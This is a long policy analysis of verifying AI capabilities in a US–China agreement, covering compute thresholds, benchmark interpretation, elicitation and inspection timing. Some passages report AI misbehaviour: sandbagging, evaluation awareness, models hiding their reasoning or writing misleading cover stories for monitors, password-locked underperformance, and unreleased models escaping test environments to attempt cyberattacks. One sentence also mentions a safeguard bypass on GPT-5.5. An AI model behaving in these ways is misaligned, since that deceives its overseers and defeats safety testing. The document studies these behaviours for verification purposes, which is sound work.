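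These scores may overstate the Chinese models' abilities, because benchmarks don't capture everything a model can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but eight months behind on CAISI's own benchmarks, some of which were unpublished. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a model Zhipu released in June was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier.

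Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, set off a similar argument. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his remark with K3's benchmark scores, which it took as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But British and American government testers found K3's cyber skills well below those of the newest leading models (UK AISI and CAISI 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still estimated that such models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, within Amodei's range.

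The cost of running a model is an even worse guide to its ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that one set of benchmarks cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3, 57 per cent less than on Claude Fable 5 but 3.4 times as much as on GLM-5.2. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms account for only about a threefold drop.

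### Can thresholds be repaired?

Governments could lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within three years. About 32 H100s can do that much computation in 90 days, so the rule would then cover many universities and small companies. Barnett therefore suggests restricting research that makes training more efficient, but admits this would be hard to verify, especially inside secret state programmes.

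Other proposals add exceptions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but lowering it to perhaps 10^24 for those whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* would halve the American threshold for developers who save compute by enlarging an existing model. The researcher Sara Hooker thinks any threshold written into law is likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Beyond Training* defends thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that may need closer attention.

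Compute is still a fairly good guide to who is ahead. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency tenfold, their effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows fiftyfold. A rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would then be about seven months behind, close to the lag that CAISI measured. The lag would be 12 months if efficiency grew only twofold a year, and five months if it grew fiftyfold. The match with CAISI's figure may be partly coincidence, because distillation also helps the rival.

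Compute thresholds therefore work better as warnings than as limits on ability. A very large training run is a sign that someone may be about to advance the frontier, whatever that run can achieve by then. Daley likewise defends training compute as a near-term warning indicator, but not as a permanent proxy.

### From a capable model to a powerful state

A state gains power from AI only if its companies and armed forces use it. James Lewis argues in an essay for CEPA that AI is a software tool rather than a weapon, and that private companies develop it mostly for profit. Lewis thinks people who talk of an arms race overlook the many steps between having the software and getting results from it. He would judge companies by revenue and market share, and countries by market share and national income.

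A country can gain more from wide adoption than from a better model. Suppose one country's best model saves its users 20 per cent of their working time, and a quarter of workers use it. A rival's model saves its users 15 per cent, but 60 per cent of workers use it. The first country saves 5 per cent of its total working time and the rival saves 9 per cent.

The benefits also cross borders. Fortune reports that the American start-up Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses another for simpler tasks. This is a problem for Lewis's own measures, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that many others rely on, and a secret military system may earn nothing.

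*National Power After AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that a major invention changes the value of what states already have. Railways favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. Between the world wars, the German army gained an advantage by reorganising around motor vehicles and radios. An index of national power with fixed weights would miss such changes.

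Against all this, Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models one way this could happen, in which AI does a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress would keep accelerating only if two things improved fast enough:

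- **Capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Without it, the tasks that only humans can do hold up the rest.
- **Efficiency**, the amount of research each chip can do on those tasks. Without it, the same chips are spread over more and more work.

Tadepalli measures the returns to research as the number of times AI capability or efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Recent trends suggest returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95 per cent ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which also determines how quickly compute thresholds become outdated. The share of simulations with lasting acceleration rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest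 efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments and train systems, which could slow progress.

AI efficiency now improves perhaps tenfold a year, so a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about three. A rival might make up for that by adopting AI more widely. If efficiency improved tenfold a month, the same lead would amount to a factor of a million. Armies and firms would still need time to use what the leader had built, but a rival could hardly compensate by using much weaker models more widely.

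## Can AI capability be tested directly?

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a government might prefer to test the model itself, as it would a weapon. A nuclear explosion releases a definite amount of energy, its yield, so seismologists in different countries who record the same explosion are trying to measure the same quantity. American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet tests in the 1980s, and instruments at the Soviet site helped correct their estimates.

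A model's ability has no standard unit of measurement. Testers give the model tasks and count how many it completes, so the result depends on the tasks, the instructions, the tools and the time allowed. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake. In early July 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Later that month, a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI gave the same model's score on that test as 24 per cent.

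### What a score means

A benchmark score means little on its own, because anyone can raise it by choosing easier tasks. To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI adapts a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability, *a*, and each task a difficulty, *d*, and that the model's chance of completing the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. A computer finds the values of *a* and *d* that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Its 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent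 of the time. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind in hacking.

Exam questions also differ from paid work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This score is closer than an exam score to what a government wants to know about a rival's economy, though it covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer.

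### Why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, for example by improving the instructions, supplying tools or allowing more computation. Small changes can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt from its developer, Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The prompt was only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

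A score is a lower bound on ability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it under those conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another attempt. In the joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model with a true success rate of one in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), and testers might then conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack.

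To rule out an ability, testers would have to try about as hard as an adversary would. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one attempt on the test network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An intelligence service could afford thousands of attempts. AISI also says its results probably slightly understate what the best open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities.

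The lower bound holds only if the test is sound. If benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised the answers. A simulation can also be easier than the real task. AISI's network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that got through it might still fail against a well-protected company.

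### Right once or right every time

The same model can look strong or weak depending on how reliable it needs to be. An attacker who can keep trying until something works may need only one success in ten. An army that wants a model to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones needs it to be right every time.

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times. From the answers, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

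Suppose a model attempts a question six times and answers correctly five times. Its single-try score is 83 per cent. If we pick four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are correct is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 33 per cent. The chance that at least one is correct is 100 per cent, because only one of the six is wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
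| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart by the stricter standard of 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly across the questions, it would have met that standard only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). It did better because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

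These results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. People working without tools answered 91 per cent of the main questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Elicitation also made a large difference. Gemini 4 Carbon's score by the stricter standard fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent when it did less reasoning before it answered.

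### How big a jump was Claude Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Some people suspected that the claims were marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought they seemed "overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

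Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and working out how to exploit it to do damage.

The jump in exploiting weaknesses was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

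Epoch AI gives two reasons why some testers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. On many of the benchmarks, the best models also already scored near the maximum, which can be well below 100 per cent. In ExploitGym, models try to take control of programs through 898 known weaknesses, but its developers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the weaknesses make this possible. If the true ceiling is 65 per cent, a model that scores 40 per cent has done about 62 per cent of what is possible.

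The choice of benchmark could change which model scored higher. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. On a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview scored 66 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, though that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so companies were searching much harder. An older model might have found as many flaws if companies had spent as much on it. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

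A count of the flaws an AI model finds in code measures both the model's ability and the effort put into the search. To separate the two, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget. Allied analysts had a similar problem with German flying bombs when they counted components and missed the shortage of sheet metal.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bomb, an AI model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. It might follow rules it would otherwise break, or perform worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Giving the model more attempts doesn't help much against sandbagging, because the failures are not random.

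Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs that the model has recognised a test. Sometimes a model writes that it is probably being tested. Zvi discusses this "verbalized evaluation awareness" in Mythos Preview in *Claude Mythos #3*. If such remarks become less common, it is hard to tell whether the model is recognising fewer tests or just writing about them less.

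This method could become less useful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These are anonymous accounts rather than published experiments, so they don't show how often this happens or whether it has distorted any particular score.

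A developer could also train a model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then give inspectors the model but not the password. Inspectors who had the weights could check for this by briefly training the model on similar tasks. If a few examples produced a large improvement, the model had probably been able to do the tasks already. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence that the model couldn't do them, because the training might have failed.

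### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the most extensive public tests of a rival country's AI. The table compares some of its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with those of two American models.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
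| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model was within about 5 points of Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the public benchmarks, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two that were not public. Some of the public tasks might have been in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model was also 14 points behind on the public hacking benchmark. It may have been weaker at the kinds of task DeepSeek had left out of its own report.

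CAISI also tests safeguards and political content. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. When CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

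Critics doubt that an American agency can judge Chinese models neutrally. In 2025 NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published the centre's first evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a security scare and noted that it contained no evidence of malicious code or hidden ways into users' systems. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, also suspected a political agenda behind the 2026 evaluation. It contrasted CAISI's chart, which showed the gap widening, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that showed it staying about the same.

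This disagreement is partly about units. CAISI reports that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months. An eight-month lag is 320 points if the best models gain 40 points a month and 480 if they gain 60, so faster progress widens the gap in points even when the lag in months stays the same. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. That can still be a large difference near the top of a benchmark, since a model that scores 94 per cent makes twice as many errors as one that scores 97.

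The criticism of Lutnick's language is fair, but the measurements are more credible. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Britain's AISI, using its own hacking tests, found DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Britain is an American ally, but its testers used different tasks and reported a narrowing gap, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to make Chinese models look bad.

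Elicitation remains the easiest way for a biased tester to affect the result. An agency could lower a rival's score by not trying very hard to get the model's best performance, and nobody could prove it from the score alone. CAISI partly guards against this by using the developers' recommended settings. Anyone, including DeepSeek, can also download the same weights and repeat the public part of the tests.

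China also tests AI models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, describes a programme at CAICT, a government research institute, for which Chinese companies can register. In the United States, political support for testing has varied. *CAISI Letter*, by US senator Budd (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in its AI testing unit.

### Models that outsiders can't reach

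CAISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly because Zhipu had published the weights. The centre downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers, so it controlled the settings and knew which model it was testing. Kimi K3 was harder to test because of how it was hosted, and the British and American testers could run only some of their hacking tests. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before it was due to publish the weights. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

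Developers decide when this access begins. In August 2026 Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Closed models stay on the developer's servers, so a foreign government can send them questions but can't examine them or switch off their safeguards. Friendly governments can get more access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on a model the public could not use, and CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards disabled. China has no comparable arrangement with American companies.

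Testing released models also reveals little about the models that companies keep to themselves. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than anything they have released. The anonymous sources did not quantify the difference, but public evidence shows that it matters. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

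Comparing released models can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between countries, because companies may have better models they haven't released. Suppose the best released Chinese model is eight months behind the best released American one. If the leading American company has an internal model six months ahead of its public one, and the leading Chinese company has released its best, the real gap is 14 months. If the Chinese company also has an internal model, ten months ahead of its public one, the real gap is only four months.

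This problem could get worse, because employees at both American companies are debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would also take away a rival's best chance to test them. An internal model can still help its owner write software, do research or find weaknesses in other countries' systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

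An unreleased model resembles the missiles the Soviet Union left off its INF Treaty declaration, but it is much easier to hide than a missile, which has to be stored in a building. The model is a file, and the computers that run it may look no different from those that run the public version.

### What an inspector would need

A treaty that limited what models could do would have to give inspectors much more access than CAISI has had. Inspectors would first need to make sure they were testing the right model. Even when nobody is cheating, testers can easily end up with the wrong one. Epoch AI's review shows that testers who used the early version of Mythos Preview underestimated the final version. Inspectors would need a list of every advanced model a company had trained, including unreleased ones, and training records to check that the list was complete. They would also need a version without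 safeguards, because they could mistake a refusal for an inability.

Next, inspectors would need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. In Britain's evaluation of GPT-5.5, expert testers found a way around the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version, even though OpenAI was cooperating. If a government did not cooperate, inspectors could compare a sample of the answers its computers had produced with those of a trusted copy of the tested model.

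Inspectors would also need time, because finding the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability takes experts much longer than running the tests, and nobody can say for certain when they have finished. The tests themselves can be cheap to run. Ten attempts on AISI's simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost about $850. The inspected company would worry about letting inspectors retrain its model, because anyone who can do that usually holds the model's weights and could copy them.

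Finally, both sides would have to agree on the tests. If they published the tasks in advance, a company could train its model to pass or fail them. If the inspectors kept the tasks secret, the company could suspect them of choosing unfair ones. The inspectors could hand over a hash of the tasks before the test and reveal the tasks afterwards, but they would have to write new ones for the next inspection. Some tasks, such as those that test knowledge of biological weapons, would be too dangerous to reveal.

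Methods for testing AI capability are unsettled even within one country. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft American guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

A treaty would also need a rule for how many successful attempts count as a violation. Suppose it banned models that could break into a network like AISI's more than half the time. If inspectors ran ten attempts, a permitted model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would have about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding at least six times, and they would wrongly accuse its owner. With 100 attempts, the chance of a false accusation would fall below 2 per cent, but a banned model that deliberately failed would still pass.

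## Would the United States and China accept such checks, and would the warning come in time?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but they had not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or check each other's claims. Presidents Trump and Xi had met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

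### What the summits produced

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two results on AI from the visit. The governments would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government seems to have announced that the November round took place.

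*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely but use different names for the subject. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's State Council nevertheless wrote "AI".

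After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Human involvement would also be hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer has to press a button before a strike, but not that the officer does more than approve whatever the computer recommends.

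In China's account of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The account does not mention verification. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

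Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September agreements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

An incident channel could be useful in that role. In 2026, unreleased models at American companies broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. If such a model attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would urgently want to know whether the US government had ordered it. Washington could use the channel to deny it, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the denial. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first SALT agreement and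 25 years before American inspectors reached Soviet missile bases.

### Would restraint suit both sides?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether this is true depends on how much a country would gain by racing while the other held back. The table shows country A's payoffs in an invented example.

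| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because A might lose control of what it builds. A should then hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will too. Verification helps by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

If racing alone is worth 5, A does better by racing, whatever B does. An agreement can still work if B would notice the cheating in time and start racing too, which would leave A with 2. If the chance that B does this is *q*, A expects 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from cheating. When *q* is at least one-third, that is no more than the 4 A gets from keeping the agreement. A fairly weak system of checks could therefore be enough, but only if it gives B time to respond.

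An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because the balance of power survives if both countries reach very powerful AI at about the same time. By the same reasoning, a country well ahead has less to gain. Daley thinks both countries might accept monitoring if each expected any lead to be temporary and feared the cost of catching up in an emergency. If a large lead could be permanent, the country ahead would have little reason to take part.

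The country that is behind has the opposite worry. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The form of the limit therefore matters. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese run 10^26. A freeze at current levels would preserve the tenfold gap, while a common ceiling of 10^27 would let China catch up, which the United States might not accept. Bessent has said that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

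Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get China to agree. The obvious target is China's supply of computing power, but the threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Washington announced tighter chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, without offering to lift them in return for limits on AI. Rhodium Group expects American policy to settle somewhere between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly, which would make both the threat and the reward less convincing. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is building its own chip industry. Threatening to stop selling H200s would therefore achieve little, while cutting off smuggled and rented chips would hurt China more.

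In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down are misreading China's capabilities. Estimates that the United States has several times as much computing power as China support this view. Tests of models support it less, because they put the best Chinese models only about eight months behind. A mutual slowdown would not use up that lead, but an eight-month pause by the United States alone might, if China kept advancing at the same rate without new American models to learn from.

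The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, is more pessimistic about China. It says the Chinese government has long sought a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make firm commitments or keep them. The talks since then have not tested this claim, because their published results contain no limits on AI development that China could break.

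### Daley's feedback loop

Even if both governments wanted a deal, they would have to agree on how much inspectors could see. Coe and Vaynman showed how the risk of spying can prevent an agreement. Daley argues that in AI this risk feeds on itself:

1. A government that fears spying limits the data it gives inspectors.
2. With less data, the other government is less sure that nobody is cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
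4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis can reveal more than a government meant to share. A weekly total of chip use looks harmless, but a year of such totals could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, or store it until it had a more capable AI model to analyse it. The inspected government therefore has to consider what its data might reveal years from now.

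Past negotiations suggest that governments can break the loop. In the INF talks, American officials dropped their demand to inspect any site they chose because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. Reciprocity might also limit American demands over AI, where the United States has at least as many secrets to protect as China. Better seismometers did not increase the fear of spying, because they reveal little about the host country. Daley's argument is strongest for AI checks that collect detailed records from inside a data centre, and weaker for a count of chips.

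Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate the information the treaty calls for from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government. No equipment could stop a rival from learning things through its own spies and satellites.

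Daley also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before opponents of a deal can use them to block it. The experts would agree beforehand on what a cheater could do, disclose who funds them and have others repeat their tests. This could help settle whether a method of cheating is practical, but not how much risk to accept, which was also in dispute when the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

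### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Panda and James McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. In their view, AI researchers can learn most from how nuclear negotiators turned technical work into agreements and lasting institutions. They advise governments to avoid planning only for the worst case, take definitions seriously, assemble technical advisers, and start the technical work before a political opening appears. They also propose an exchange between experts on verification.

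The 2026 summits support the point about definitions. The leaders have not said what minimum guardrails are, and the governments' published wording does not define an AI incident. A treaty on training runs would raise harder questions. If a company trains a model for 60 days, stops for a week to fix a fault and continues with new data, inspectors need a rule for whether to count one run or two. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, training that used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would be a violation if counted as one run, but legal if counted as two runs of 0.6 × 10^26.

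Panda also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche about the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. But Panda and McKeon regard verification as one of the few areas where the comparison is still useful. Daley similarly calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that neither could escape destruction in a war. There would be no such balance if one country could win the AI race outright.

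The comparison may also be unwelcome in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't show what the Chinese government thinks, but if it believes arms control helped to weaken the Soviet Union, it will not be persuaded by hearing how well the inspections worked.

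Joint technical work would avoid some of these difficulties, because governments can test a sensor together without first agreeing on a limit. American and Soviet scientists did this at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. Daley proposes that AI agencies, companies and independent scientists run short trials of possible checks, unofficially at first if necessary. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban took 20 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

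### Companies would have to take part

Private companies own most of the chips and models that an AI treaty would cover, whereas governments owned the missiles that inspectors counted. Daley expects AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers to do much of the checking, under national laws that require them to keep records they can't secretly alter. Developers want to keep their weights and training methods secret, cloud providers their customer information, and chip makers their designs.

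American developers may be more willing to slow down than their government. Salib and Goldstein report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. A company can support a slowdown and still object to inspections, especially if a competitor might learn what the inspectors saw. A trailing company also has more to lose from a freeze than the leader, just as China has more to lose than the United States.

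Private ownership also means that an American company could exceed the limit without telling the White House, and China would still hold the United States responsible. Each government would therefore have to police its own companies as well as check the other country. An AI treaty would need the equivalent of both nuclear safeguards and nuclear arms control verification. It would also need the cooperation of other countries that host chips, such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent them.

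### How long would a violation take?

A check is useful only if it leaves time to act. The table compares how long several steps towards a weapon or a powerful model take. The AI figures assume that H100s run at 40 per cent of their top speed and that a developer can keep them all working together efficiently, which gets harder as their number grows.

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Building a Soviet submarine missile launcher | About 2½ years |
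| Building a Soviet ICBM launcher | About 1½ years |
| Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts | 3–12 months |
| Turning plutonium metal into bomb parts | 7–10 days |
| Training with 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s | 90 days |
| The same on 71,000 H100s | 41 days |
| The same on 320,000 H100s | 9 days |
| Copying one terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| The same at 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

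A training run can take longer than the last step towards a bomb. But a state that already has the chips can shorten the run by using more of them, and better methods can shorten it further. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, a result that took 90 days would take nine on the same chips.

Monthly inspections would therefore not be enough. Three would fall within a 90-day run, but a nine-day run would have only a 30 per cent chance of being inspected. Continuous sensors could raise an alarm within a day, if they perform as well on real sites as they have in simulations. Governments would then have to confirm the alarm and decide what to do.

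If the alarm takes one day, confirming it takes two weeks and deciding on a response takes another two weeks, the whole process takes 29 days. A 90-day run would then have 61 days left and a 41-day run would have 12, but a nine-day run would have finished 20 days earlier. If intelligence agencies discovered a run at a secret site only on day 60, confirming and deciding would take another 28 days, leaving two days of even a 90-day run.

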